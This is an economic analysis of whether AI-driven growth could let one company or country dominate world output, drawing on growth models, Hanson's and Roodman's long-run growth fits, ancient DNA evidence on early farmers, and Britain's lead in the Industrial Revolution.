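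That is decent evidence for weak links, but it depends heavily on ChatGPT's answers. If the true pace of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, the minimum gap between machines and people in private business falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2017) looks for signs that information technology is about to make growth explode. He argues that this would require an elasticity of substitution above 1 between information and other inputs to production. Computers would then take a rising share of all inputs, and growth would speed up as that share rose. In his example, with an elasticity of 1.25 and technology that makes capital 10 percent more productive each year, growth becomes extremely fast after about 70 years.

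He ran six tests on American data up to about 2015. Productivity growth had not risen, and mismeasurement of digital products was too small to hide a surge. The ratio of capital to output was not rising either, and estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour were too close to 1 to tell whether it was above or below. Two tests were weakly positive, since capital's share of income and information technology's share of capital were both rising. But at the recent pace, capital's share would not reach 80 percent, the level at which growth takes off in his example, until about 2100.

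A separate test covered 89 kinds of consumer spending since 1929. The share of spending tended to fall slightly for products whose prices fell fastest, as Baumol would expect, but this slowed growth by only about 0.1 percentage points a year.

Aghion and colleagues found almost no relation between the number of robots an industry installed from 2004 to 2014 and the change in capital's share of its income. Robots were still rare outside the car industry, which bought more than half of all new ones in 2014, so any effect would have been hard to detect.

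All these data are about machines that each did a narrow range of tasks. They are a good guide to what happens when technology improves some tasks and not others, but a much weaker guide to how many tasks AI will fail to improve.

### When machines can do every task

If AI and robots replace people in every task, the slow sector made of human labour disappears. Output then depends only on the number of machines and how good they are:

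Y = A × K

K is the stock of machines and A is what each unit of them produces in a year. If an economy invests a share i of its output, and a share d of its machines wears out each year, then:

growth rate of the machine stock = i × A − d

Jones and Tonetti start with A at 0.4, investment at 20 percent of output and wear at 5 percent, which gives growth of 3 percent a year. If better technology doubles A, growth rises to 11 percent, and a second doubling raises it to 27 percent. Each improvement permanently raises the growth rate, and automated research makes the improvements come faster. Davidson's argument about large economies depends on this feedback from output to AI labour.

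*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, found that growth models consistently predict explosive growth once AI can replace people in most or all tasks. They thought such growth was about as likely as not by the end of this century, provided that automation becomes nearly complete. They pointed out that many objections to this prediction hold only if σ is small.

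The two sides therefore share most of the mathematics. Growth also explodes in Jones and Tonetti's model once machines take over the last task, and Jones and Tonetti disagree with the optimists mainly about how soon that will happen. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, because it expects automation to come earlier than Jones will consider. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) makes a similar point about the model by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, in which growth can reach a singularity despite bottlenecks if machines take over tasks quickly enough.

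Aghion and colleagues consider a superintelligence that does all cognitive work while physical work stays as it was. Because physical work is essential, they expect the direct effect on output to be modest. The effect would be enormous if the superintelligence could also invent much better ways of doing physical work, but the laws of nature may prevent that in some cases. Computers have become about a hundred billion times faster since the Second World War, whereas power stations have improved only modestly and face a physical limit on how much heat they can turn into work.

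Nordhaus is less worried about such limits, because technology can reduce the resources that a task needs. The energy required for a calculation has fallen about ten-trillion-fold since the 1940s. But calculation is an unusually favourable example, because its output, unlike a bridge or a meal, doesn't have to contain a certain amount of matter.

Models that include bottlenecks represent them crudely. *GATE* (2025), a large model of AI automation, uses one constant for how well AI and human labour complement each other, although this probably varies between tasks and over time. It also leaves out laws that might reserve some jobs, such as a judge's, for people.

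Bottlenecks seem likely to delay very fast growth for as long as people remain essential to a substantial part of production. But they are a weak reason to think it will never happen, because firms have a strong incentive to automate whichever step has become the most expensive.

### Who gains from a fast sector

Suppose one country owns the whole fast sector in the earlier example and another owns the whole slow sector. They trade, and competition sets the prices. At σ = 0.5, a thousandfold rise in the fast country's output cuts its share of world income from 30 percent to 0.04 percent, and its absolute income falls almost 500-fold. The other country's income doubles, though it produces no more than before. At σ = 2, the same rise lifts the fast country's share of world income to 93 percent.

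*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) uses the economist Pascual Restrepo's definition of a bottleneck. A task is a bottleneck if output can grow without limit only when the amount of the task, or the value of one more unit of it, also grows without limit. If nobody can supply more of the task, its price has to keep rising as output grows, and the owner of the existing supply receives the increase.

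When σ is well below 1, each country's share of world income therefore ends up close to its share of the slow sector, which is the bottleneck. A country that owned all of the fast sector and a quarter of the slow one would start with 47.5 percent of world income and end with about 25 percent. To end with 90 percent, it would need to own about 90 percent of the slow sector.

Computing is a fair test, because few products have ever improved so much. A chip has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. According to Jones and Tonetti, the share of American business income that goes to computers rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent. (That is the return on owning computers. The profits of the companies that design them may have followed a different path.)

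Nordhaus's figures suggest why the share rose before it fell. He estimated the elasticity between computers and other capital at 1.33 for 1965 to 1989, 1.05 for 1989 to 2000 and 0.60 for 2000 to 2015. At first, businesses found so many new uses for cheaper computers that they spent a growing share of their investment on them. Later, the new uses no longer made up for the falling prices. AI may still be at the early stage, when the owners of a fast sector gain. A leader who understood this could use the profits to buy up bottlenecks before prices collapsed. The elasticity for software was still 1.25 in the last period, which is a reason not to assume that such a collapse is near.

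The growth rates in Jones and Tonetti's data imply that American farms became about ten times as productive between 1950 and 2021, while business as a whole became about 2.4 times as productive by 2023. Yet farming's share of output and employment has been falling towards zero. Farmers grew far more food with far fewer people, and most of the benefit went to consumers.

If the last bottleneck turned out to be work that only people can do, each country's share of world income would tend to match its share of the world's workers. No country has more than about a fifth of those workers, so it would be very hard for one to dominate economically. But many such services have to be provided in person. A nurse in India cannot relieve a shortage of nurses in Ohio without moving there, so rich countries might keep more of the income than their population suggests.

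### When the leader dominates anyway

The fast country loses in this example because competing firms keep producing more and cutting their prices. A monopolist of the fast sector could restrict output instead. At σ = 0.5, it would earn the most by cutting output to 43 percent of the original level. World output would fall by 29 percent, and the monopolist's share of it would rise from 30 to 50 percent. The only company with advanced AI would therefore have reason to ration it. Rationing could fail if even one competitor had a similar system, so the number of AI suppliers matters at least as much as how fast AI improves.

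The result also fails if one country owns both the fast sector and its own supply of everything else. It can keep the technology at home and use it across its whole economy, where falling prices only move income from some of its citizens to others. Suppose a country begins with a quarter of world output, does not trade, and makes some of its tasks limitlessly productive, while the output of its other tasks and of other countries stays the same. Jones and Tonetti's formula then gives these results:

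| Tasks made limitlessly productive, by share of spending | Output multiplies by (σ = 0.3) | Share of world output (σ = 0.3) | Output multiplies by (σ = 0.5) | Share of world output (σ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.2 | 28% | 1.4 | 32% |
| 90% | 2.7 | 47% | 10 | 77% |
| 99% | 7.2 | 71% | 100 | 97% |
| 100% | No limit | Almost all | No limit | Almost all |

If weak links hold back growth, most of the gain from automation comes at the end. A country that had automated nine-tenths of its economy might still look like an ordinary large power, then pull away within a few years as it automated the rest. A long period of modest differences in growth between countries would therefore be poor evidence that none will ever dominate. Weak links would also give followers time to catch up, provided the followers were automating the same tasks only slightly later.

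Aghion and colleagues suggest one reason why followers might fall further behind. AI may make copying other people's inventions almost automatic, but only for countries that can afford the machines. Poorer countries would have to assign more and more of their researchers to learning what is already built into machines elsewhere, and the gap between countries would probably widen. They offer this as a conjecture, and it depends on advanced AI staying expensive.

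Finally, market value can badly understate power, because something can be cheap when it is abundant and still be indispensable. In the example at σ = 0.5, the fast sector ends up with 0.04 percent of all spending. But if its owner cut supplies back to their original level, world output would fall by 30 percent, and cutting them off entirely would reduce output to zero. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that weak links may slow the benefits of AI while speeding up its dangers, since breaking one link can stop everything that depends on it. His example is an AI with superhuman programming skill that someone could use to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. Such an AI might add very little to measured output.

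Coey argues in *Beware arguments from cost disease* (2025) that total output could grow slowly even while AI transforms large parts of the economy and greatly raises living standards. The same could be true of armies. Nordhaus noted in 2017 that pay's share of American defence spending had risen slightly over two decades, and concluded that information technology had not yet replaced many soldiers. But if σ is below 1, spending would shift towards pay even while electronics made weapons far more effective, so the budget is a poor measure of what an army can do.

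Nordhaus also expected any military lead in AI to be temporary, like earlier leads in machine guns, tanks and nuclear weapons. He quoted the mathematician John von Neumann, who thought in 1955 that a technology could be kept secret for perhaps five years. A country whose factories doubled their output every year would increase it 32-fold in that time.

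## What earlier jumps in growth did for those who went first

World economic growth has sped up enormously at least twice, when people took up farming and later industry. The pioneers' gains each time are evidence about AI that doesn't depend on equations for AI-driven growth. Hanson concludes from this evidence that pioneers gain less with each jump.

### Hanson's growth modes

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) divides the past two million years into a few long eras, or growth modes, in which the economy doubled at a roughly steady pace. Hanson used 54 estimates of world output, nearly all by the economic historian Brad De Long. Nobody recorded output in the distant past, so De Long inferred it from population, assuming that people were richer when their numbers grew faster. For the period before 10,000 BC, Hanson substituted two newer population estimates.

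In his model, a new way of producing things starts small inside the old economy, grows at its own faster rate and eventually outweighs it. If x is the output of the old mode and y that of the new one, then:

total output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

When a is 1, the two simply add up. A larger a makes the changeover more abrupt, and an a close to zero stretches it out. The best fit gives these figures:

| Growth mode | Output doubles every | Overtakes the previous mode | Speed-up over the previous mode |
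|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | (no earlier economy) |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC | about 250-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | about 140-fold |
| Next mode, if the pattern holds | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks | unknown | 140-fold to 250-fold |

In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), Hanson used rounder numbers and estimated that after the next jump the economy would double every week to month. He thought the most likely cause was a machine that could do most mental work, because wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries, whereas an improvement to any single industry would affect only a small part of the economy. The foraging economy doubled about nine times and the farming economy about seven before a faster-growing economy replaced each of them. The industrial economy has already doubled about ten times, so by that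 count the next jump is overdue. Animal brains doubled in size 16 times before humans appeared, and a comparison with that era puts the jump around 2075.

Two or three past jumps are very little to extrapolate from, and growth since 2000 has been slower than Hanson's model implies. The model puts growth in world output at about 5.7 percent in 2026, rising towards 11 percent a year, but the IMF expects 3.1 percent for 2026. Part of the difference arises because De Long added a fourfold increase between 1800 and 2000 to account for better products that ordinary statistics miss. The model did better in Hanson's own check on older data. A version that adds four growth modes, fitted only to data up to 1900, predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and the version in the table predicted 22-fold. Output actually grew 37-fold.

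The fitted values of a are 2.4 for farming and 0.094 for industry. Hanson attributes the difference to farmers competing with hunters for the same land and labour, while industry and farming helped each other. Better farming freed workers for factories, and factories improved farming. This matters to everyone who doesn't go first, because a new mode of growth can push them out if it needs their land or make them richer if it gives them access to better tools, and AI could do either.

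### Why the gains might shrink

In *History of Transition Inequality*, a 2008 blog post, Hanson looked at how much the pioneers of earlier jumps gained. The origin of humans was close to a total takeover. At times, at most a few thousand individuals gave rise to everyone now alive, and later waves of people leaving Africa almost completely displaced earlier ones. The shift to farming was less one-sided. Hanson estimated that invading farmers contributed 20 to 50 percent of the later population in Europe, Africa and Bali, with the rest coming from locals who learned to farm in time.

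For industry, he started from Western Europe, which had about 18 percent of the world's people in 1500. He thought it unlikely that more than half of the people alive today descend from those Western Europeans, and concluded that they had multiplied their share of the population by less than 2.5, though going from 18 to 50 percent is a factor of 2.8. He added that they had gained more in output.

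The next day, in *Outside View of Singularity*, Hanson gave three possible reasons for the decline.

The first reason is that fewer generations now pass each time the economy doubles. At 25 years per generation, the foraging economy took about 9,000 generations to double, the farming economy about 36, and the industrial economy less than one. If a head start lasts for a fixed fraction of a doubling time, pioneers now have far fewer generations in which to outbreed everyone else. Hanson acknowledges that this reason is sensitive to how long a generation lasts. That is a serious weakness when the argument is applied to AI, because a company can copy a program in minutes.

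He is more confident that better communication limits displacement. When groups can't learn from one another, a useful discovery spreads mainly when the people who have it replace those who don't. Once others can copy it, they survive and use it themselves.

Hanson's remaining reason is that people who depend on each other are less able to displace each other. Britain started the Industrial Revolution but, in his view, gained little relative to the rest of Western Europe, while Western Europe gained considerably more relative to outsiders. As trade connects larger areas, it should become harder for a small group to leave the others behind. He therefore expects the next jump to produce only moderate inequality, and does not expect an AI in a basement to take over the world.

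### What ancient DNA shows about the first farmers

Hanson wrote before anyone could measure the farmers' contribution well. According to *The genomic footprints of migration* (2025), archaeologists had known since 1925 that farming spread into Europe from the Near East, but its effect on the local population remained unclear until geneticists sequenced whole ancient genomes between 2012 and 2018.

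Farmers replaced far more of Europe's population than Hanson thought. *Local ancestry inference identifies robust evidence of selection in Neolithic Europe* (2026) puts the ancestry of Europeans in the early farming period at about 80 percent farmer and about 20 percent forager. The forager share rose later as farming communities absorbed neighbouring foragers. Tsoupas, Reyna-Blanco and colleagues (2025), in *Local increases in admixture with hunter-gatherers followed the initial expansion*, compared simulations of the spread into central Europe with DNA from 67 prehistoric people and also found that mixing increased locally after the farmers arrived.

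Few foragers seem to have taken up farming by learning it. Forager ancestry fades gradually across Europe, at a rate that depends on how often foragers learned to farm or intermarried with farmers. If farming had spread only through migration, that ancestry would have disappeared completely. *Modeling the European Neolithic expansion suggests predominant within-group mating* (2025) uses this pattern to estimate the rate of learning from more than 1,500 ancient individuals. It concludes that farmers mostly had children with other farmers and passed on little of their way of life to outsiders.

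This evidence supports one part of Hanson's argument and weakens another. If the migrating farmers began as 1 percent of the combined population (an illustrative figure) and ended with 80 percent, their share relative to everyone else's rose about 400-fold. Western Europeans' relative share rose less than fivefold if they went from 18 to 50 percent. Measured in descendants, farming did far more for its pioneers than industry did, and the new figures widen the difference. But most locals in Europe did not learn to farm fast enough to keep up, even though farming is easy to observe and needs no secret knowledge.

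Early farmers took about 2,800 years to spread from the Balkans to Denmark, long enough for the farming economy to double roughly three times. *Population genomics of post-glacial western Eurasia* (2024) dates the arrival of their ancestry to about 8,700 years ago in the Balkans and about 5,900 years ago in Denmark. It also found a sharp divide along a line from the Black Sea to the Baltic, with large-scale replacement of hunter-gatherers to the west.

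The farmers lived in thousands of separate communities, none of which controlled the rest, so this was not local dominance. People adopted farming independently in at least seven parts of the world, according to *Why are the Danes so Individualistic?*, an essay on economic history. Early farmers grew in number, but the essay adds that they were much shorter than foragers and lived no better.

### Is an AI company like a blacksmith or a continent?

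Hanson bases his trend on three main cases: humans, farming and industry. Three numbers in random order fall steadily one time in six, so the pattern could easily be chance. He also mentions the first many-celled organisms and says their descendants came to dominate life on Earth. A reader of his blog objected that they dominate only the tiny part of life that people find interesting.

His measure is also a problem. Another reader argued that the inequality that matters is in power, and by that measure the rise of industry looks much more unequal. Europeans came to rule much of the world, though most people there are not their descendants. A country or company that dominated through AI might not affect anyone's ancestry.

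How much a group gains from going first also depends on its size. No single blacksmith came to dominate the world through industry, but some countries gained a large advantage for a time, and Europe as a whole came close to dominating everyone else. If AI companies are like blacksmiths, a few will get rich. If they are like countries, the leading ones may dominate together while keeping each other in check, and if one of them is like a continent, it may dominate alone.

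Hanson's point about interdependence suggests that a company resembles Britain within Europe if it buys its chips from the same suppliers as its rivals, hires from the same pool of researchers and sells to the same customers. Its success will then pull its rivals along. It would resemble a continent only if it could do without those shared suppliers, researchers and customers.

Copying may also be harder this time. A reader of *Outside View of Singularity* pointed out that anyone can take apart a plough or a loom, whereas a company can keep an AI's code on its own server and let customers use only the results. Davidson notes that rivals can still train on a model's answers, so the difference is real but smaller than it looks. The relevant warning is that humans, whom no other species could copy, took over almost completely. The European foragers suggest that even when copying is possible,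 it can be too slow.

### One smooth acceleration?

The same record can be read without any jumps. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fits a single equation to world output since 10,000 BC:

growth rate = s × output^B + δ + random shocks

Here s is a constant and δ allows for wear and loss. Growth is exponential if B is zero and superexponential if B is above zero. Davidson's equation for the larger and smaller economies has a B of 1. Roodman estimates B at 0.55, so when the economy becomes ten times as large, it grows about three and a half times as fast. When he ran the equation forward thousands of times from 10,000 BC, actual output mostly stayed near the middle of the simulated outcomes. On this reading, the rises in growth that came with farming and industry were fluctuations around a single long-run trend.

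Roodman's curve reaches infinity in 2047, by his median estimate. He takes this as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest, not as a forecast of infinite output. He thinks the economy might expand enormously, perhaps through AI, or collapse if growth destroys the natural resources it needs. Curves of this type have a poor record of predicting dates. Hanson's best-fitting curve reached infinity in 2004, and von Foerster's population curve did so on 13 November 2026.

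When the equation is used to predict each figure from the one before, output is above the predictions by a growing margin in 1820, 1870 and 1913, and below them by a growing margin since 1960. One would expect this pattern if industry was a separate jump followed by steadier growth, as Hanson thinks. Hanson's model also fits more closely than a hyperbola, with an average error of 1.7 percent against 10 percent, but some of that advantage comes simply from having eight adjustable numbers instead of two or three.

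In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Ben Garfinkel tests the claim that the growth rate rose with the size of the economy from the start of farming until the 20th century. He accepts that growth sped up around the Industrial Revolution but finds little support for a steady acceleration before it. When he fitted a similar equation to world population up to 1700, the exponent relating the growth rate to population size came out between −0.2 and 0.5, so the data couldn't rule out zero. Roodman replied that Garfinkel was mainly arguing against an exponent of 1, but that any exponent above zero eventually leads to explosive growth. He agreed that growth may well have accelerated in episodes.

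Paul Christiano defended the acceleration with simpler arithmetic. If the economy grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, the same rate over the previous 10,000 years would have multiplied it about 13,000 times, far more than anyone believes, so growth must have sped up. But if the economy only doubled, the same calculation gives about 60-fold growth, which is quite believable. The argument depends heavily on how many people were alive in AD 1, and a database that Roodman uses puts a 75 percent margin of error on that figure.

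Numbers for earlier periods are less reliable. For 10,000 BC the margin of error is 100 percent, and Roodman assumes that everyone then lived on the equivalent of $400 a year. One of Hanson's two substitute figures, half a million people around 750,000 BC, seems to come from a multiplication error. Roodman found that the original author's figures for inhabited land and population density give 9.65 million. That is more than the roughly 4 million people alive when farming began, so it would imply no overall growth between the two dates. Hanson's other figure, about 10,000 people two million years ago, comes from genetic evidence about our own ancestors and may omit many people who left no descendants. His doubling time of 224,000 years for the foraging era therefore means very little. Hanson concedes in *Testing My Growth Model* that the data on foragers and early farmers are poor.

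Some economists doubt that even modern growth is exponential. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, finds that productivity rises by roughly constant amounts instead of constant percentages, with the amounts stepping up around 1650, 1830 and 1930. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, report that professional forecasts also fit this pattern. Additive growth would help followers catch up in relative terms. If one country's productivity is 2 and another's is 1, and each gains 1 every decade, the leader's advantage shrinks from 100 percent to 9 percent in a century. But the size of the gains has jumped before, and the pattern doesn't rule out another jump.

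Holden Karnofsky argues in *A note on historical economic growth* that whether Hanson or Roodman is right matters little for the future, because extending either pattern gives explosive growth within about a century. He accepts that the case would be somewhat weaker without a smooth acceleration. Both forecasts assume that the past pattern will continue, and Philippon's results give some reason to doubt that it will.

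### What world totals leave out

Even with perfect figures for world output, we would know little about who owned it. Suppose AI-run production began as a millionth of the world economy, about $126 million a year, and doubled every 2.3 weeks while the rest of the economy stayed the same size. It would equal the rest after 46 weeks. World output would follow the same curve whether one company owned all of that production or every country had a share. The early growth would also barely show in the total, since the new production would be only a thousandth of it after 23 weeks.

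The totals matter for dominance in one way, because a lead of a given length puts a firm further ahead when output doubles faster. At 2.3 weeks per doubling, a firm with a thousandth of world output and a six-month lead would end up with about 70 percent of world output if nobody else grew in the meantime. But this can't happen if leads shrink in proportion to the doubling time, as Hanson's argument about generations assumes, because a lead that lasted two doublings in the industrial era, or about 30 years, would last less than five weeks, and the firm's output would only quadruple.

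We can't tell from the long record whether leads shrink like that. Separate histories for each region might help by showing how far one pulled ahead before the others responded. Roodman considered fitting his equation to Eurasia, Africa and the Americas separately but found the data too thin. Eurasia makes up most of the world total throughout, and estimates for the Americas before Europeans arrived are few and uncertain.

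## Britain and the Industrial Revolution

The Industrial Revolution is the only great jump in growth for which historians have separate figures for the pioneer and its rivals, so we can check how far Britain pulled ahead after about 1760, how long its lead lasted and which countries overtook it.

### How fast Britain grew

British output grew by just under 2 percent a year in the early nineteenth century, as the economic historians Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley showed in the 1980s and early 1990s. Historians had previously believed in a sudden take-off, with annual growth rising from 1.1 percent until 1800 to 2.7 percent over the next three decades, but those figures relied on a study that had corrected for inflation with an unsuitable price index. Harley's *British Industrialization Before 1841* found that industry had grown about a third more slowly than earlier estimates implied. Industry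 must therefore have started from a higher level, and Harley put its output in the mid-eighteenth century at nearly twice the accepted figure.

Stephen Broadberry and colleagues later rebuilt the accounts from the output of each sector and found slightly lower growth rates still for 1800 to 1830. *The Sources of British Economic Growth since the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2019) uses their series for the years before 1855.

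| Period | Output, growth per year | Output per hour worked | Total factor productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1700–1760 | 0.67% | 0.25% | 0.15% |
| 1760–1780 | 0.85% | −0.01% | 0.05% |
| 1780–1800 | 1.48% | 0.46% | 0.27% |
| 1800–1830 | 1.62% | 0.29% | 0.19% |
| 1830–1856 | 2.36% | 1.11% | 0.46% |
| 1856–1873 | 2.38% | 2.06% | 1.34% |
| 1873–1913 | 1.86% | 1.06% | 0.68% |

(Total factor productivity is the part of growth that extra labour and capital don't explain. Economists use it as a rough measure of technical progress.)

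Output rose about 2.6-fold between 1760 and 1830, mostly because more people were working with more equipment. An economy growing at 30 percent a year would grow as much in under four years. A later review, *Understanding productivity growth in the industrial revolution* (Crafts, 2021), again concludes that growth sped up gradually.

For the comparison with other countries, the usual source is Maddison (2001), in *The World Economy*, who estimated national output back to 1500 and beyond. These are his shares of world output, adjusted for differences in prices between countries:

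| | 1500 | 1700 | 1820 | 1870 | 1913 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 1.1% | 2.9% | 5.2% | 9.1% | 8.3% |
| France | 4.4% | 5.7% | 5.5% | 6.5% | 5.3% |
| Germany | 3.3% | 3.6% | 3.8% | 6.5% | 8.8% |
| United States | 0.3% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 8.9% | 19.1% |
| China | 25.0% | 22.3% | 32.9% | 17.2% | 8.9% |
| India | 24.5% | 24.4% | 16.0% | 12.2% | 7.6% |

From 1820 to 1870, Britain's best half-century, its output grew by 2.05 percent a year and the rest of the world's by 0.84 percent, a gap of 1.2 percentage points. If that gap had persisted, Britain would have needed about 190 more years to reach half of world output. But between 1870 and 1913, Britain grew slightly more slowly than the rest of the world.

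Even at its height, Britain didn't grow much faster than its closest competitors. Germany grew by 2.01 percent a year from 1820 to 1870, Belgium by 2.25 percent and the United States by 4.20 percent. Only France, at 1.27 percent, clearly fell behind. Britain gained share of world output mainly because Asian economies grew very slowly or, in China's case, shrank.

Britain's lead in manufacturing was much larger. Its share of world manufacturing was 1.9 percent in 1750, 4.3 percent in 1800, 19.9 percent in 1860 and 22.9 percent in 1880, according to Paul Bairoch's estimates, which appear in Macmillan's *The Industrial Revolution and the Global Divide*. The rise from 1800 to 1860 implies that British manufacturing grew an average of nearly 3 percentage points a year faster than the rest of the world's. By 1900 Britain's share had fallen to 18.5 percent, and the United States had 23.6 percent.

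### Where the eightfold rise comes from

Davidson uses the eightfold rise in Britain's share as a precedent for the United States. In the Forethought essay, he suggests that a similar rise would give the country about 70 percent of world output, well above his threshold of half.

Davidson's eightfold rise in Britain's share of world output runs from 1 percent in 1500 to 8 percent in 1900, according to Forethought's footnotes. Maddison's figures support it, but the first 260 of those years came before the Industrial Revolution, and a later start gives a much smaller rise. Davidson multiplies the current ratio of American output to the rest of the world's, 1 to 3, by eight. The table repeats his calculation for four starting dates, each time ending in 1870, when Britain's share was the highest Maddison records. Maddison gives no figure for 1760, so that row assumes the share rose at a steady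 rate between 1700 and 1820.

| Start | British share at the start | Rise in share by 1870 | Rise in British output relative to the rest of the world's | American share after the same relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1500 | 1.1% | 8.0-fold | 8.7-fold | 74% |
| 1700 | 2.9% | 3.2-fold | 3.4-fold | 53% |
| 1760 | 3.9% | 2.3-fold | 2.5-fold | 45% |
| 1820 | 5.2% | 1.7-fold | 1.8-fold | 38% |

A gain like Britain's, measured from 1760, would leave the United States with just under half of world output. AI could have a larger effect than steam and cotton machinery did, but the case for that depends on what AI can do, and Britain's history provides little evidence for it.

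The figure for 1500 is also the least reliable. Where Maddison lacked evidence, he assumed a growth rate, such as 0.14 percent a year for German income per person and 0.1 percent for Eastern Europe. He assumed that African incomes didn't change between 1500 and 1700.

Much of the rise in Britain's share of world output came from population growth. Dividing Maddison's output figures by his figures for income per person gives Britain 3.9 million people in 1500 and 31.4 million in 1870, an eightfold increase, while France's population grew about 2.6-fold. If Britain's population had grown only as fast as France's, and its income per person had still reached its actual 1870 level, Britain would have produced about 3 percent of world output that year instead of 9 percent.

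The economic historian Gregory Clark goes further in *What made Britannia great?*, arguing that the new technology helped Britain's competitors about as much as it helped Britain. He bases this on a comparison of wages in the north and south of England, Ireland and the Netherlands. On his account, Britain was already richer before the Industrial Revolution, and its growing power from 1740 to 1850 came from unusually fast population growth. Maddison's figures partly support this. British output rose from half of France's in 1700 to 1.4 times France's in 1870, and population accounts for about 70 percent of that gain (measured in logarithms). But British income per person also rose relative to France's after 1820, from 1.4 times the French level to 1.7 times.

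Britain's population growth is hard to separate from its industrialization. According to *Industrialization* (Crafts, 2014), population growth above about 0.5 percent a year pushed British wages down in the early eighteenth century. A century later, the population was growing by 1.4 percent a year and output was growing even faster. Without new technology and imported food, the extra people would probably have been much poorer, and the population might have grown less.

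Maddison counts the colonies separately, so their output accounts for none of the eightfold rise. His figures for the United Kingdom do include Ireland throughout. Adding India, Canada, Australia and New Zealand would raise the British share of world output to about 23 percent in 1870 and 18 percent in 1913. The remaining colonies would add a little more, but the whole empire still produced far less than half of world output.

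### Cotton, iron and everything else

The British economy was growing slowly while a few of its industries changed radically. Before the Industrial Revolution, British cotton makers could not compete with India's under free trade. By 1850, Lancashire alone had 46 percent of the world's cotton spindles, and by the same figures Britain as a whole had about 70 percent. This was local dominance, if the term can apply to a single industry.

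But textiles, metals and machine-making employed only 13.4 percent of British workers in 1851, fewer than domestic service and distribution did. Most services apart from transport hardly changed. As a rough guide, if only one sector improves and it makes up 13.4 percent of the economy, its productivity must rise by 3.4 percent a year to raise the whole economy's by 0.46 percent a year, the rate Crafts estimates for 1830 to 1856.

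Steam made even less difference at first. Crafts estimates that it added 0.014 percentage points a year to total factor productivity between 1760 and 1830, or about 1 percent over those 70 years. Early engines burned too much coal to be worth using in most places, and until about 1830 British industry got more power from water than from steam. Steam contributed most in the third quarter of the nineteenth century, nearly 100 years after James Watt's patent.

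Better evidence has since shown that more Britons already worked in industry in 1750 than historians had assumed, so industry must have raised its output with fewer new workers than they thought. Crafts (2014), in *Productivity Growth during the British Industrial Revolution*, therefore raises his estimate of productivity growth within industry, but the finding that the whole economy grew slowly still holds.

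Cotton also shows that a lead can last long after others have learned the technology. Lancashire still had about 46 percent of the world's spindles in 1903, although its wages were six times Japan's and nine times China's. Crafts attributes this to the concentration of suppliers, skilled workers and merchants in one small area, which made each firm more productive and which a rival could not reproduce by buying the machines. Sytsma's flywheel, in which a leader gets better by using its technology more, would work in a similar way. Lancashire's advantage lasted for generations but did not extend to other industries.

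### Keeping the machines at home

British governments tried hard to stop the technology from spreading. Weightman's *The Industrial Revolutionaries* describes eighteenth-century Britain as full of foreign spies, some posing as tourists or workmen. They came from Russia, Denmark, Sweden and Prussia, but the French were the keenest. Few reliable textbooks existed, so the best way to steal a process was to bribe someone who knew it. In 1719 Parliament banned craftsmen from emigrating to rival countries and set a penalty for enticing them, according to Grove Atlantic's extract from the book. Parliament was then worried about losing iron founders and watchmakers. After about 1750 its concern was textiles, and it banned the export of tools and machines as well.

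One of the people Parliament had in mind was John Holker, a Catholic from near Manchester who supported the exiled Stuart kings. He worked for the French government for several decades. ERIH's *On Early Technology Transfer* describes how he obtained samples of English products and tools and persuaded experienced workmen to move to France.

Skilled workers did more than sample machines to spread British technology abroad. Buying a machine or a set of drawings often wasn't enough to start production, as Grace's Guide's *Expatriate British Engineers in the Industrial Revolution* points out, so foreign governments and firms looked for engineers who could build and run the equipment. Samuel Slater, who had trained in a Derbyshire cotton mill, sailed to the United States in 1789 and set up spinning machinery in Rhode Island from memory. William Cockerill, a Lancashire mechanic, was building textile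 machines in what is now Belgium by about 1800, and his son's works near Liège later made steam engines.

*Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977) traces Britain's bans on the emigration of skilled workers and the export of machinery through the records of the Board of Trade, which coordinated the policy. Officials showed great ingenuity, but Jeremy found that the rules grew more contradictory and harder to enforce. Parliament lifted the ban on emigration in 1824 but kept the ban on exporting machinery until 1843. Between those years, a mechanic could legally take his knowledge of a machine abroad but could not always ship the machine.

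Cost probably slowed the spread of machinery at least as much as the law did. The economic historian Robert Allen estimates that in the 1770s a spinning jenny, an early machine for spinning several threads at once, returned 38 percent a year on its price in England, 2.5 percent in France and minus 5.2 percent in India. Wages were high in England, so a machine that saved labour paid for itself there, while a French manufacturer who knew about the jenny had little reason to buy one. Crafts objects that the jenny would have paid for itself even at French wages if it had cost as little in France as in England. If so, the main obstacle was a shortage of people who could build machines cheaply, which would explain why mechanics like Cockerill were so valuable.

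Copying an AI program, unlike copying a spinning jenny, doesn't require a mechanic, though running the copy requires chips.

### How the others caught up

The next table shows the ratio of British manufacturing output per person to that of each of six other countries, using Bairoch's index from Macmillan's *A History of Western Society*. The index is rounded to whole numbers, so the early ratios and those for China and India are crude.

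| Britain's output per person as a multiple of | 1750 | 1800 | 1830 | 1860 | 1880 | 1900 | 1913 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 1.1 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| United States | 2.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| France | 1.1 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 3.2 | 3.1 | 2.6 | 1.9 |
| Germany | 1.3 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 4.3 | 3.5 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| China | 1.3 | 2.7 | 4.2 | 16 | 22 | 33 | 38 |
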